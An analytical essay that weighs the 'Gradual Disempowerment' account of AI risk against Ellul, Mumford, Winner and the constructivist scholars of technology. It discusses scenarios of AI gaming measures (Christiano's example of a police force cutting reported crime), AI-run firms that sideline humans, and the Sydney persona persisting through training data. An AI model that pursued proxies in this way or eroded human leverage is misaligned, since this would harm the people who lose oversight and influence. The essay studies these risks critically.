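*Gradual Disempowerment* takes its evidence from rentier states, whose governments live on income from oil or minerals and so have little need for taxpayers. A commenter on the paper's page on the LessWrong forum called this one of its few concrete points and wanted more like it. The evidence on rentier states is mixed. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth was associated with less democratic government, but Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, who followed countries over a much longer period, found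 in 2011 that growing reliance on resources did not make them more authoritarian.

Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and remains one, which suggests that established institutions can survive a change in where a government's money comes from. This offers limited reassurance about AI, because the Norwegian government still taxes wages and needs Norwegians to teach, nurse and serve in the army. With general-purpose AI, it might not need them for any of these.

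### Why the three might fail together

People treated badly by one part of society have often used another part to put it right. Individual mill workers in nineteenth-century Britain could do little about their hours, but they organised, reformers and newspapers took up their cause, and Parliament passed laws limiting the working day.

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could count on this with AI. If AI destroys wages, the obvious remedy is to tax AI profits and give people the money. But the government would then depend on the AI companies for revenue instead of its citizens. The companies could spend part of their remaining profits on lobbying. They might also supply the public with most of its news and much of its companionship, so fewer people would see anything to object to.

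The argument depends on feedback between the economy, culture and the state, which can also help people. A government alarmed by mass unemployment might regulate AI companies more strictly, and voters who disliked artificial companions might elect politicians who restricted them. The more serious problem is that strikes, tax revolts and mutinies all work because people are hard to replace. AI that could stand in for people in general would weaken all three at about the same time, even if trouble in the economy never spread to culture or the state.

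### Earlier arguments about AI

Other AI risk researchers had already described people losing control without a coup, mostly through competition. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom imagined a population of artificial or uploaded minds in which those that spent time on play, love or art lost out to those that only worked. The survivors might build an intricate and productive civilisation that contained nothing of value, perhaps not even consciousness. Bostrom thought preventing this would require an authority able to control competition worldwide.

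Dan Hendrycks applied a similar argument to present-day companies and armies in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection requires variation, inheritance, and traits that affect how widely their bearers spread. AI systems meet these conditions because developers build different ones, copy those that work and drop the rest. Hendrycks expected the competition to favour AIs that take over human roles and behave selfishly, whatever their developers intended.

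Paul Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) explains how AI could worsen existing bad incentives. Developers can most easily train AI systems to pursue goals they can measure. A police force that wants less crime may settle for reducing reported crime, which a sufficiently capable AI could do by discouraging victims from reporting. At first, people would notice such problems and correct the measure. Christiano feared that as the systems improved, people would find it harder to tell whether a good score reflected a good result.

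The "production web" is the most vivid account of the economic version. Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell told this story in *TASRA* (2023), their classification of large-scale risks from AI. In the story, companies adopt AI management tools, and the companies that automate the most make deals fastest. These companies come to trade mainly with one another, and their human board members can no longer follow what they do. Eventually the companies use up or destroy resources that people need but machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

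Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguished "decisive" catastrophes, in which AI suddenly overwhelms humanity, from "accumulative" ones. In her accumulative scenario, manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption weaken society until it collapses under a shock it could once have survived. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario needs no such collapse, and their society might run smoothly. They mainly add the idea of implicit alignment to this earlier work, which offers a reason why competitive economies and states have treated people tolerably well so far, and why that might change.

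### Who would own the machines?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects to the economic part of the argument on the grounds that if automated companies earn nearly all the income, it should be expected to go to their owners. It accepts that people would no longer earn wages, but says some would by default still own capital, which would bring in a great deal of money. A shareholder in the tenfold economy could therefore be rich without working.

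*Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* replies with the example of the landed aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, a small class owned almost all the capital, most of it land. Industry then created new kinds of capital, and the landowners lost their dominance to people who were better at building and running factories, without anyone having to confiscate their estates. Human shareholders might likewise lose their dominance to AI systems that find and manage investments much better than they can.

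The comparison with Britain's landowners supports both sides of the argument. The landowners declined slowly, and a marquess was still prime minister in 1902. They lost power relative to the industrialists, while many of their families stayed rich. This is what Kulveit and colleagues mean by relative disempowerment, and plenty of people would accept it. But the industrialists were also human. For shareholders to lose out to AI systems, those systems would have to own property themselves or control it so completely that legal ownership no longer mattered. Being better at business would not be enough to bring about either.

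An index fund, which holds a small piece of every large listed company, would protect someone who doesn't want to rely on skill less than it seems to. During a rapid technological change, the most valuable companies may be private or may not exist yet when the investor buys. Shareholders also need courts that will enforce their claims and governments that will not seize their assets, as the Bolsheviks seized the estates of Russian landowners with valid title deeds in 1917.

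*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* concedes that only a small fraction of people would own the capital. If they kept control, humanity as a whole would not have lost power, but a few people would hold nearly all of it. The ownership objection is therefore a good reply to the claim that automation alone would take the economy out of human hands. It is little reassurance to people without shares, who would lose their leverage either way. They would have to rely on the owners' generosity or on a government that taxed the owners, in which case the tax example applies to them.

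### Would aligned AI protect people?

Another objection is that the argument only works if AI is misaligned, because people could hardly lose control to machines that did what they wanted. For example, everyone could have an AI adviser cleverer than any lobbyist, which would warn them if a new tax law weakened their position and help them organise against it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* says the interesting version of the argument assumes an intermediate amount of misalignment, in which AI systems serve people imperfectly but don't seek power. It finds this version possible but not convincing.

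Whether alignment would prevent gradual disempowerment depends on what "aligned" means. If an aligned AI is one that does what its developer or owner wants, then a perfectly aligned AI will help a company dismiss its staff and help a finance minister find the cheapest way to placate the public. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* therefore calls this a "Phase 2" problem, one that people would face after they had solved alignment and prevented catastrophic misuse. A more ambitious definition, in which an aligned AI protects the interests of humanity as a whole, rules out gradual disempowerment only by assuming that somebody has already solved the problem.

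Loyal advisers would not remove the pressure to compete, either. The owner of the law firm might prefer a world in which people still read contracts, but even an adviser that knew this would have to tell her that her firm will close if she does not automate before her rivals. To get what she prefers, she needs an agreement that binds her rivals too.

The objection is most persuasive here, because AI advisers might make such agreements far easier to reach. They could negotiate terms among thousands of firms, detect cheating and draft laws to enforce the terms. But people would still need something to bargain with, and threatening to withhold their labour would give them no leverage if nobody wanted it. Aligned AI advisers could therefore do a great deal to protect people if they became common while governments and employers still needed people, but much less if they arrived afterwards.

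Another criticism also concerns the order of events. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) finds that Kasirzadeh's scenario and that of Kulveit and colleagues both assume that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose influence. This is a strong assumption, because AI companies need chip factories, power stations and investors who expect somebody to buy the product. Mass unemployment could bring riots, bank failures or a hostile government long before companies could survive by trading with one another.

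Kulveit and colleagues could answer that an interruption leaves the incentives in place, so firms would resume automating after the crisis. That may be right, but by then people would know what automation had done to them, and companies and governments would still need their work.

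## Which of the older claims anticipated gradual disempowerment, and which did not?

Nearly any bad news about technology seems to confirm a warning that machines will diminish people, so such a warning is almost certain to look prophetic eventually. Ellul, Mumford and Winner therefore deserve credit for anticipating gradual disempowerment only where their claims describe the same mechanism, with the same causes leading to the loss of influence by the same steps, and where events could have shown those claims to be false. A claim that predicts a similar outcome through a different mechanism anticipates only the outcome.

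The distinction matters in practice. Suppose one engineer expects a bridge to fall because its cables are rusting, and another because its foundations are sinking. If the bridge falls because the cables snap, both predicted the collapse, but only the first could have said what to repair.

Even this test makes the critics look better than it should, because it starts from the 2025 argument and looks back for matches. Many of their claims have no counterpart in that argument, so the grades in the table don't measure how often the critics were right. For example, Mumford (1970), in *The Myth of the Machine (Vol. II)*, treated preparation for nuclear war as a religion that demands human sacrifice, and described planners who could contemplate killing a hundred million people in a day.

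| Claim | Closest older version | What would count against it | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| No villain is needed | Ellul on self-interest, Winner on whoever is in charge | New leaders or owners regularly change course | Mechanism |
| Institutions capture what should check them | Winner on regulators | Regulators mostly stay independent | Mechanism |
| Measures displace goals | Winner on testing | People keep noticing and correcting bad measures | Mechanism |
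| Competition punishes refusal | Ellul on the choice of methods | Groups that refuse do as well as the rest | Mechanism |
| Comfort hides the loss of influence | Mumford on the bribe | People guard their influence just as closely as they get richer | Outcome only |
| Propaganda shapes wants | Ellul on propaganda | Campaigns seldom change what people want | Outcome only |
| People lose protection once nobody needs them | Mumford on disobedient workers | Rulers and employers treat people equally well after automating | Mechanism in Mumford, for obedience only; not at all in Ellul or Winner |

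### Where the mechanism matches

Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence without any AI system plotting to take it from them. In their examples, everyone involved wants something ordinary. Companies oppose regulation to protect future profits, states compete in AI research, and people want others to stop sneering at their romances with chatbots.

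Ellul's general theory is a little different, because his technicians choose the most efficient method after losing any other standard, whereas the people in Kulveit and colleagues' account respond to rewards. But Ellul's account of history nearly matches theirs on this point. He calls special interest "the great motive force" behind the modern enthusiasm for technique, and adds that no single interest was responsible. The French revolutionary state developed techniques to use against its enemies, and manufacturers developed them for profit. In Ellul's telling, James Watt had perfected his steam engine and was facing ruin until Matthew Boulton saw how much money it could make. Workers came to support technique later, for the sake of comfort.

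An economist could accept all of that. It conflicts with Ellul's claim elsewhere that profit is only an excuse for adopting techniques, but it is the better account, and it matches the mechanism later proposed for gradual disempowerment. It is also falsifiable, as is Winner's claim that whoever is in charge will have to take roughly the same steps. Mumford is less helpful because he wavered over whether anyone was in charge. By 1970 he was calling nuclear planners "these new controllers of human destiny", which again blames particular people.

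Winner also anticipated the capture of institutions. The managers he described used money and their near-monopoly of information to influence the officials who were supposed to restrain them. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of the tobacco industry, which spent decades trying to influence both government policy and public attitudes to smoking. Its methods were much like those of Winner's managers, although the tobacco companies wanted sales and the managers wanted certainty for their plans.

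Winner deserves only modest credit for this, because the idea was already common. The political scientist Marver Bernstein had argued in 1955 that regulatory commissions tend to come to serve the industries they regulate. Winner added the link between such capture and the size and interdependence of technical systems.

He did not anticipate what Kulveit and colleagues call a shifted burden, in which a government does what people ask of it and still leaves them weaker. For example, taxing AI companies to replace lost wages would make people dependent on the government, and a law against manipulative AI could give officials power over what the public reads and hears. Both could happen without anyone corrupting or outmanoeuvring the officials. Ellul came nearer to this when he argued that every remedy for technique would be more technique, but he argued from a definition rather than from who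 depends on whom, as Kulveit and colleagues do.

Winner also closely anticipated the concern about measurement. He described American schools drifting towards whatever the College Board's examinations could record. Kulveit and colleagues quote Christiano's fear that machine learning would increase people's ability to "get what we can measure". In both accounts, people choose a measure because they cannot observe the goal directly, then pursue the measure so hard that it stops tracking the goal.

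Christiano and Winner differ on what happens to the goal. Christiano's police force, which reduces reported crime by discouraging victims from coming forward, may still have a chief who wants less crime and would be appalled to learn how the figures fell. In Winner's reverse adaptation, the chief would gradually come to mean by "crime" whatever the figures record, so learning this would not trouble him much. Winner's version seems harder to correct, since nobody is left to object. Christiano's seems more dangerous in the short run, because a capable AI could find ways to improve the figures that no police officer would think of.

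Winner's account is also a useful warning about how Kulveit and colleagues propose to monitor disempowerment. They suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, and using the complexity of legislation as a proxy for whether people can understand it. A company could score well by having a manager approve everything the software recommends, and so could a parliament that passed short laws and left the details to an AI system. The measures would still be worth having, but someone would need to check them against actual cases.

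The closest match is Ellul's account of what happens to people who refuse to adopt efficient methods. Kulveit and colleagues expect decision-makers who resist pressure to replace people to be "displaced by those who do not". This applies to governments as well as companies, since a government that insists on human soldiers and administrators may fall behind its rivals. Ellul described the same dilemma for individuals. He argued that anyone who keeps to traditional or moral methods must lose to people who use efficient ones, and that adopting the efficient methods makes it possible to win but means giving up the freedom to choose.

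Ellul was far too sure about the first half of this. He did not say how often the person who refuses loses, or how long it takes, and a village baker with loyal customers may ignore industrial methods for her whole career. That is a reason to think he exaggerated, but a claim must have some content to be exaggerated, so his passes the test.

Mumford wrote constantly about war but did not make this argument. He held that keeping the threat of war alive was the surest way to hold the megamachine together, which makes war something rulers use to keep their own organisation in line. In Ellul's dilemma and in the 2025 argument, rivalry also constrains the rulers, who might be glad to escape it.

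### Where only the outcome matches

Ellul reports that French workers were still demanding the suppression of machinery in 1848. They had borne the hardships of industry and seen few of the gains. Between 1850 and 1914 they got shorter hours, public transport, medicine and better housing, while Marx taught them that their masters were to blame and the machines would set them free. By the end of this period, Ellul says, society "was converted". Mumford's bribe works similarly, and he thought rewards had partly replaced the coercion that earlier megamachines relied on.

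Kulveit and colleagues also describe comfortable people who have lost their influence. Under what they call relative disempowerment, the usual economic statistics would look excellent, so people might not notice that companies and governments were taking them into account less and less.

But a bribe is given in exchange for something. The systems that Ellul and Mumford described distributed goods because they needed people to work and to buy what the factories made, which gave those people some leverage. In the 2025 gradual disempowerment scenario, people's cooperation is no longer needed, and their comfort depends on property rights or on political decisions that could change. Mumford therefore described the contented public correctly, but the reason he gave for its contentment would disappear under full automation.

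It is harder to judge whether Ellul's account of propaganda anticipated gradual disempowerment. Ellul argued in *Propaganda*, published in French in 1962, that people who absorb a party line come to repeat it with conviction as their own judgment. *Excerpts from Ellul's "Human Techniques," The Technological Society* (Ellul and Lewis, 2024) connects this with the way people adapt to machines. In both cases the aim is a society without friction, which amounts to "total integration".

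Ellul anticipated the mechanism behind only part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument about culture. They expect companies to spend their growing wealth on shaping public opinion. They also expect AI systems to find psychological weaknesses faster than today's website designers, who already show users different versions of a page and keep whichever holds their attention.

Kulveit and colleagues' main claim about culture, though, is that AI systems could keep a harmful idea in circulation without any humans believing it. Their small example is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and developers trained later models on this text. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in Llama 3.1, a model from a different company.

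Nobody had campaigned for Sydney, but that alone would not have surprised Ellul. He recognised a diffuse "sociological propaganda" that spreads without a plan, as Hollywood films spread the American way of life. But even this kind needs people to carry it, and Ellul was interested in how it fitted them for their place in society. He anticipated the outcome, people whose wants are no longer quite their own, but did not consider a culture that could do without a human audience. Kulveit and colleagues think that change would remove the old limit on harm.

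### Captive parts and dispensable people

Mumford's bribe and Ellul's propaganda did not fully anticipate gradual disempowerment, because both belong to systems that go to great lengths to secure the cooperation of people they need as working parts. Ellul and Mumford thought of being a working part as a kind of slavery. For Kulveit and colleagues, it is what has protected people, and the danger is that companies and governments will stop needing them.

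The two sides describe the improvements of 1850 to 1914 as part of the same bargain, but they emphasise different parts of it. Ellul focused on what workers gave up in return, which was their resistance. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, focus on why workers were offered anything. They emphasise that states extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed taxes, educated workers and willing soldiers.

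Neither description quite accounts for the timing. Factory owners also needed workers in 1840, yet treated them wretchedly. One change after that was that French law allowed strikes from 1864 and trade unions from 1884. Ellul argued that industry could treat people as it did only because the individual was not part of "a group able to resist economic pressure". He improves on the later argument here, since workers can seldom withhold much unless they act together.

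Several passages in the older books nevertheless seem to anticipate people becoming unnecessary. The best known is Ellul's remark that a technician who compares methods and picks the most efficient is not really choosing, and that a machine could do the same. To a reader in 2026, this sounds like a forecast of software replacing managers.

Ellul meant that the technician was not free, since he had nothing left to decide. He did not ask what would happen to the technician's salary, or his standing with his employer, once somebody built the machine. Ellul's remark supplies a premise that Kulveit and colleagues need, that AI could take over decisions as well as physical work, but he drew a different conclusion from it.

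Ellul did expect machines to displace people more widely. Heystee explains that, in his view, technique steadily reduces the human part in any operation, for airline pilots and statisticians as well as factory workers. Where engineers cannot yet remove a worker, they train him to behave more like the equipment.

A passage on policing, which Heystee quotes in a note, suggests fairly clearly that Ellul expected displaced workers to be given another place in the system, whether they wanted one or not. He argued that when the economy requires ever more production, people cannot be allowed to produce nothing, so the police must find ways "to put these useless consumers to work". This was a natural assumption in postwar France, where the government was recruiting labour from abroad. It is nearly the reverse of gradual disempowerment, in which nobody would force people to work because nobody would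 have any use for what they did.

A passage in Ellul's later book *The Technological System* (1977) could have led him to the other view. He describes a vast automated process, run from a single control room, that still needs a person who is well trained, responsible and "proof against sabotage or striking", because the damage would otherwise be too great. A worker who can do that much damage has a great deal of leverage, and Kulveit and colleagues would expect the employer to keep such a worker happy. Ellul instead treats this leverage as a reason to require reliable workers. In practice employers do both. Nuclear power stations, for example, pay their control-room operators well and vet them carefully.

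Ellul expected people to remain captive to the technological system. He saw that machines could take over particular tasks, including some that look like decisions, but he assumed that people would always have something else to do within the system.

Mumford is harder to place. In his 1964 essay, he wrote that ancient rulers built their machines out of people, and "never bothered to invent inorganic mechanical substitutes", mainly because metal was scarce and prisoners of war were plentiful. But workers and soldiers might disobey, and Mumford thought automation had finally freed the system from its dependence on them.

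Kulveit and colleagues describe how the police and the army can restrain a government by refusing orders, but only until the government automates their work. Mumford recognized sixty-one years earlier that automation removes the need for people who can refuse. He deserves more credit for this than for the bribe, which commentators quote more often.

But Mumford had the date badly wrong. In 1964 he wrote that automation had "at last" overcome the weakness. In March 1970, about 200,000 American postal workers went on strike illegally. President Nixon sent troops to New York to sort the mail, but they were a poor substitute, and the strikers won a pay rise. The error shows that Mumford's claim was specific enough to be proved wrong, and the mechanism he described may still operate once machines can do the sorting.

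Mumford also differs from the 2025 paper on what had protected people in the past. "Gradual Disempowerment" argues that people are safe to the extent that the economy and the state need them, whereas Mumford credited villagers' ability to live without the empire. The village had its own tools, skills and food, and it resisted being absorbed. He did not argue that kings had served workers because they depended on them. He noted that even the Roman Empire, once it had broken resistance and collected its taxes, found it convenient to allow a good deal of local self-government.

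A person can have one of these protections without the other. A farmer with her own land and seed may survive if the government loses interest in her, but an accountant in a city flat will not survive for long unless someone pays or feeds him. Industrialisation took away much of the village's protection and left people dependent on others needing their work. Kulveit and colleagues' most extreme scenario, in which people cannot obtain necessities in a rich economy, is frightening largely because both protections have gone. Mumford explains how people lost the first, a loss that Kulveit and colleagues hardly discuss.

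Mumford's remarks about the removal of the worker suggest both dispensability and captivity, sometimes within one sentence. He wrote that the ultimate end of the new technics, pursued under the pretext of saving labour, was to displace life and transfer its attributes to machines, which sounds like dispensability. He then added that it would leave only as much of the organism "as may be controlled and manipulated", which is captivity again.

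Mumford welcomed the free time that machines gave people in rich countries, and hoped they would spend it on skilled work that mass production had made unprofitable. If he had thought that being needed protected people, he would have worried about this leisure. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, a population at leisure has no labour to withhold. Mumford saw that automation would deprive people of the power to disobey, but he still considered work for the machine a form of bondage and saw release from it as an opportunity.

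Mumford also supplied a case that is a problem for the later theory. He observed that Stalin's terror killed or imprisoned the state's own servants so methodically that the Soviet Union took a long time to produce enough technicians, bureaucrats and scientists, even though the government urgently needed them. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that atrocities happen, but argue that systems which depend on people eventually collapse if they fail to meet basic human needs. That may be true over decades, but the prospect of eventual collapse did not protect engineers in labour camps in 1938.

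The contrast between captive and dispensable people therefore holds for Ellul and mostly holds for Mumford, but it is less secure for Kulveit and colleagues. They compare people in an economy they can no longer influence to "cattle in an industrial farm". They also imagine AI systems that "exploit human energy" for their own purposes, and people who become a resource in cultural battles they barely understand. Ellul could have written any of these passages, and none of them describes people as dispensable. A beef farm needs its cattle, yet the cattle have no influence over the farmer because they cannot organise or withhold anything.

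If AI systems had a use for human energy, people should keep some leverage by the paper's main argument. The two ideas are consistent only if they describe different stages. AI companionship, persuasion and surveillance could first make people easier to manage, so that they didn't use their leverage while companies and governments still needed them. Later, companies and governments could stop needing them. Ellul's account of propaganda and Mumford's account of the bribe are poor guides to that later stage, but they may be good guides to the earlier one, when people could still bargain for protections that would remain once people were no longer useful.

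## Why did scholars of technology reject determinism, and were they right?

When AI researchers began to describe how people might lose control of society without a coup, most academics who study technology had considered that kind of argument mistaken for about thirty years. Their field, science and technology studies (STS), examines how people make science and technology and how both interact with society. In the 1980s many of its members took up constructivism, which explains a technology's form and success by the choices, interests and interpretations of social groups. They thought writers like Ellul had treated technology as a single force without looking closely at how people designed particular technologies.

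The approach came from the sociology of science. David Bloor had argued that sociologists should explain true and false scientific beliefs in the same way, without assuming that scientists accept the true ones because they are true. Pinch and Bijker proposed treating machines the same way in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984). A historian following this rule cannot explain a design's success by calling it the best, since people at the time disagreed about what the best design would do.

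Pinch and Bijker's scientific example was Henry Hill, a physicist who reported in 1975 that the Sun was oscillating at several frequencies. By 1978 six other groups had looked for these oscillations without finding them. Hill replied that comparing their measurements with his required assumptions about the Sun's outer layers, and that those assumptions were at fault. Pinch and Bijker used the term "interpretive flexibility" to mean that scientific findings are open to more than one interpretation, and they thought the same was true of machines.

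### The bicycle

Cyclists in the 1880s saw several bicycle designs as serious rivals, and the designs form a line only in hindsight. The usual history runs from the boneshaker through the penny-farthing to the low "safety" bicycle that people still ride, and Lawson's Bicyclette, which had a chain driving its rear wheel, looks like an important step along the way. Pinch and Bijker point out that the Bicyclette failed commercially, while some of the modified high-wheelers that the usual history treats as amusing oddities went on sale.

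Pinch and Bijker looked for "relevant social groups", whose members attach the same meanings to an object, to explain which designs survived. The riders of the high-wheeled Ordinary bicycle were "young men of means and nerve" who wanted it for sport. Women were expected to ride tricycles, and in 1885 a magazine advised one young lady that bicycling was not in itself sinful and might be excusable if she had no other way of getting to church. Another group, the anti-cyclists, threw stones and pushed sticks into the wheels.

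On this account, something is a problem only if it is a problem for some group. The height of the bicycle's front wheel was a serious problem for a woman in a long skirt but much less of one for a young man who wanted to show his nerve. The solution could be technical or social. A manufacturer could lower the wheel, or people could stop objecting to women in trousers.

Closure is the point at which the groups stop disagreeing. The puzzle, as Rosen describes it in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* (1993), is how one of the available machines became "the bicycle" while people abandoned the others. *The Social Construction*, a set of university lecture notes on the bicycle study, gives two ways this can happen. Manufacturers can advertise that they have solved the problem, or people can find that a design solves a different problem from the one its inventor had in mind. The second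 happened with the air tyre. Dunlop offered it as a cure for vibration, which sporting cyclists did not mind, and many people thought it ugly and impractical. Sporting cyclists came to want it when it turned out to be faster.

By 1898 everybody took it for granted that a safety bicycle had low wheels, a rear chain drive, a diamond-shaped frame and air tyres. Pinch and Bijker therefore describe its invention as a process that ran from 1879 to 1898, rather than an event in 1884.

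This is good evidence against a single technical path, because several designs were available and people who wanted different things from a bicycle affected which ones lasted. It is weaker evidence that a different design could easily have become standard. The story of the air tyre even resembles Ellul's "automatism", in which measuring two methods settles the choice between them. Racing cyclists decided that speed mattered, but their preferences did not determine which tyre was faster.

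A later episode is harder to reconcile with Ellul's theory. In 1933 Francis Faure, a French professional, broke the record for distance cycled in an hour on a recumbent, which the rider pedals lying back. Within a year the sport's governing body had redefined the racing bicycle to exclude recumbents, and racing cyclists have ridden upright ever since. The governing body chose the slower method after measurement had shown the other to be faster. It could do so because its rules bound every competitor. Armies and most industries have no such authority over them.

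The bicycle study counts against the claim that technology develops by its own logic, but it is compatible with the separate claim that people cannot steer it. Dunlop wanted comfort, the racers wanted to win, and women ended up with a machine they could ride. Nobody planned that outcome or could have imposed it on the others.

Donald MacKenzie and Judy Wajcman collected more cases of this kind in *The Social Shaping of Technology* (1985). In it, the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan compared gas and electric refrigerators. The gas models had no motor to hum or break down, but General Electric and its allies had far more money to spend on developing and selling the electric ones. The early constructivists were less hostile to the older critics than later summaries suggest. MacKenzie and Wajcman rejected the idea that technology develops independently of society, but they accepted that it affects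 society, and they reprinted an essay by Winner.

### How far the rejection went

In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), Dafoe, who later co-wrote the 2019 article on structural risk, reviewed 60 references from three leading journals to see how scholars were using the word "determinism". Only 25 included a judgment of the idea, and 19 of those (76 percent) were critical. The sample is small, and it shows only that the idea was unpopular, not that it was wrong.

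The historian Ronald Kline called technological determinism a "critic's term", meaning that people mostly use it for views they oppose. This makes the rejection less impressive. If hardly anyone calls themselves a determinist, opponents get to define the position, and they have little reason to choose a version that is hard to refute.

*Acting Upon Us* (Tudge and Schmitt, 2026) defines determinism as the idea that technology alone shapes society, and reports that science and technology studies has "conclusively rejected" it. None of the older critics believed in determinism of this kind. Even Ellul, who came closest, traced the rise of technique to a coincidence of social conditions. Rejecting the extreme version does not answer whether competition, or dependence on large systems, leaves people with less choice than they think.

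### What Winner thought the constructivists missed

Winner replied in *Upon Opening the Black Box and Finding It Empty* (1993). A black box is a device that people use without looking inside, and constructivists had promised to open it. Winner agreed that they had looked closely at how technologies come about, but complained that they lost interest once people had settled on a design, and so said little about how it then affected people's lives. He also asked who decides which social groups are relevant, and what happens to the groups left out.

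The air tyre, though not Winner's own example, supports both complaints. It created a large new market for rubber. In the 1890s, agents of King Leopold II of Belgium helped supply that market by taking hostages and killing people to force villagers in the Congo to collect wild rubber. Pinch and Bijker decide whether a group is relevant by first asking whether the object means anything to its members. Most of these villagers had never seen a bicycle, so they do not count as relevant on that test, even though few people suffered more because of the air tyre.

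The research method itself makes this oversight likely. *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research*, a handbook chapter, advises researchers to identify relevant groups by looking for people who mention the object in the same way. That is a sensible way to search an archive, but it will tend to miss people who left no records or who learned of a decision only when its effects reached them.

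In *The Evaluative Relevance of Social Studies of Technology*, Eduard Aibar denied that the constructivists' method implied moral or political indifference. Winner had said in an earlier version of the argument, from 1991, that they ignored "which decisions never land on the agenda at all". Aibar answered that some of their concepts were very useful for revealing such decisions. One example is Bijker's "technological frame", roughly the set of goals, theories and habits that a group brings to a technology. Aibar is right that constructivists can study excluded people. Pinch and Bijker themselves included women and stone-throwers, neither of whom had much say in the design of the Ordinary bicycle.

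Winner's remaining complaint is harder to answer. He thought the bargaining among groups might reflect deeper patterns in society that a study of the bargaining would not detect. Suppose manufacturers, unions, customers and officials argue for years about the design of a machine tool, but all assume the new one must be faster and cheaper than the last. A constructivist can record every disagreement accurately and never mention the assumption, because no group challenged it.

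Constructivists use people's interests to explain technology, but Winner's idea of reverse adaptation holds that those interests come partly from the technology people already have. If he is right, finding that people got what they wanted doesn't show that they were in control, since they may have wanted it because of the equipment they already had. But Winner offers no reliable way to tell when this has happened, and without one, claiming that there is a deeper pattern is little better than claiming there is none.

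Some sociologists sympathetic to constructivism tried to fill the gap. In *The Social Construction of Technology* (2002), Klein and Kleinman accepted that design is an open process but wanted to add ideas from political economy and the sociology of organisations. These ideas could help explain why a company with patents and a sales force usually gets more of what it wants than a group of dissatisfied customers.

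### Feenberg's middle position

Brey observed in *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology* (1997) that some philosophers, such as Winner, were criticising constructivism while others, such as Andrew Feenberg, were trying to use it. Feenberg draws on Marx as well as on STS.

Feenberg, in *Critical Constructivism*, accepts three claims that seem to conflict: technology does not follow a fixed path, capitalist and communist countries both developed it in ways that kept managers in charge, and engineers usually choose designs for sound technical reasons. The second is awkward for constructivists, because if social groups shape technology, we would expect a country that had got rid of its factory owners to build different factories.

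Feenberg answers that the Soviet Union adopted machines and methods from the West instead of developing its own technology. Western factory owners had preferred designs that moved skill from the craftsman into the equipment, which made labour cheaper and easier to pace and left workers less able to challenge management. Soviet factories acquired the same relationship between managers and workers along with the machines, though their engineers could think they were making a purely technical choice.

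This account is plausible for the early years. Soviet planners modelled the steelworks at Magnitogorsk on one in Gary, Indiana, and Ford helped them build a car factory at Gorky. It is also an alternative to Winner's view that the Soviet case shows large technical systems making similar demands on whoever runs them. But borrowing explains less about later decades, when Soviet engineers designed their own rockets and reactors and workers still did not run the factories.

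Feenberg's more general idea is "operational autonomy", the freedom of managers to make decisions without answering to the workers or neighbours affected by them. Shareholders usually leave managers alone as long as the firm meets its financial targets. Managers can then choose techniques that preserve their freedom and strengthen their position in the next choice. Feenberg sees the same pattern in schools. Teachers once had a good deal of say in judging whether pupils were learning, but when governments define education by test scores, administrators can use those scores to manage schools. Winner had described how tests narrow people's goals, and Feenberg adds that some people gain power when this happens.

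It is less clear that Feenberg has escaped determinism. Following Marx, he says that market pressure and workers' resistance compelled capitalists to act in particular ways or "disappear from the scene", whatever their motives. A mill owner in 1850 would have found this compulsion about as hard to resist as any that Ellul describes. Feenberg has moved the compulsion from the machinery to the economic system around it, which is progress because people can change the laws on property and competition but not the physics of a loom. It also brings him very close to Kulveit and colleagues, who expect competition to replace decision-makers who keep employing people.

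### Case studies and long-run trends

Dafoe thought his colleagues had dismissed determinism partly because of how they did their research. A historian who spends years on one invention sees quarrels, accidents and missed opportunities, and naturally concludes that things could have gone differently. But claims about autonomous technology usually concern whole societies over long periods, and Dafoe argued that detailed case studies cannot refute them.

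In Britain, railway engineers fought a "gauge war" over the distance between the rails until Parliament settled it in 1846. The United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before the Civil War, and the Union's victory helped one of them become the standard. *Why do we need social singularity?* correctly concludes from these episodes that a single political event can redirect an industry. But both countries built enormous railway networks, as did nearly every country that could afford one. The gauge war shows that people chose the width of the track, but reveals very little about whether an industrial country could have decided to do without railways.

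The STS scholars Pollock and Williams have made a related criticism of their own field. They say researchers know that new technologies take shape in many places over long periods, yet tend to produce either close studies of one place or broad histories, neither of which captures both the detail and the extent of the process. They favour studies that follow a technology for years across several sites. Such studies would at least give evidence on the scale where Dafoe thinks the question lies.

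Dafoe's argument is sound but limited. It protects long-run claims from one sort of counterexample but provides no evidence that they are true. It does not protect claims about particular decisions, such as Ellul's automatism, so the ban on recumbents does count against Ellul. Anyone who appeals to the long run should say how long it is, since otherwise any failed prediction can be explained away as a delay.

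The constructivists had the evidence to prove that technologies do not develop along a single path. If they thought this also refuted the claim that people cannot steer technological change as a whole, they were wrong. AI researchers revived that part of the older argument.

### The same dispute about AI

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences applies the case against determinism to gradual disempowerment. He concentrates on the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, and argues that both remain "essentially technologically deterministic" despite their attention to economics, culture and politics. He accepts that determinism has its uses, since physical and energy limits will almost certainly constrain future AI. But he thinks both scenarios treat technical progress as the driving force and people as "relatively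 static onlookers".

Jedlička's charge of determinism is only partly fair to Kulveit and colleagues. They say that institutions *may* drift away from people, and they propose ways to measure and resist the drift, which would be pointless if the outcome were fixed. At most they are soft determinists. Jedlička partly anticipates this reply. He says he also means determinism as a method of writing scenarios, in which the writer lets the technology advance steadily and then asks what happens to everybody else. That criticism seems right.

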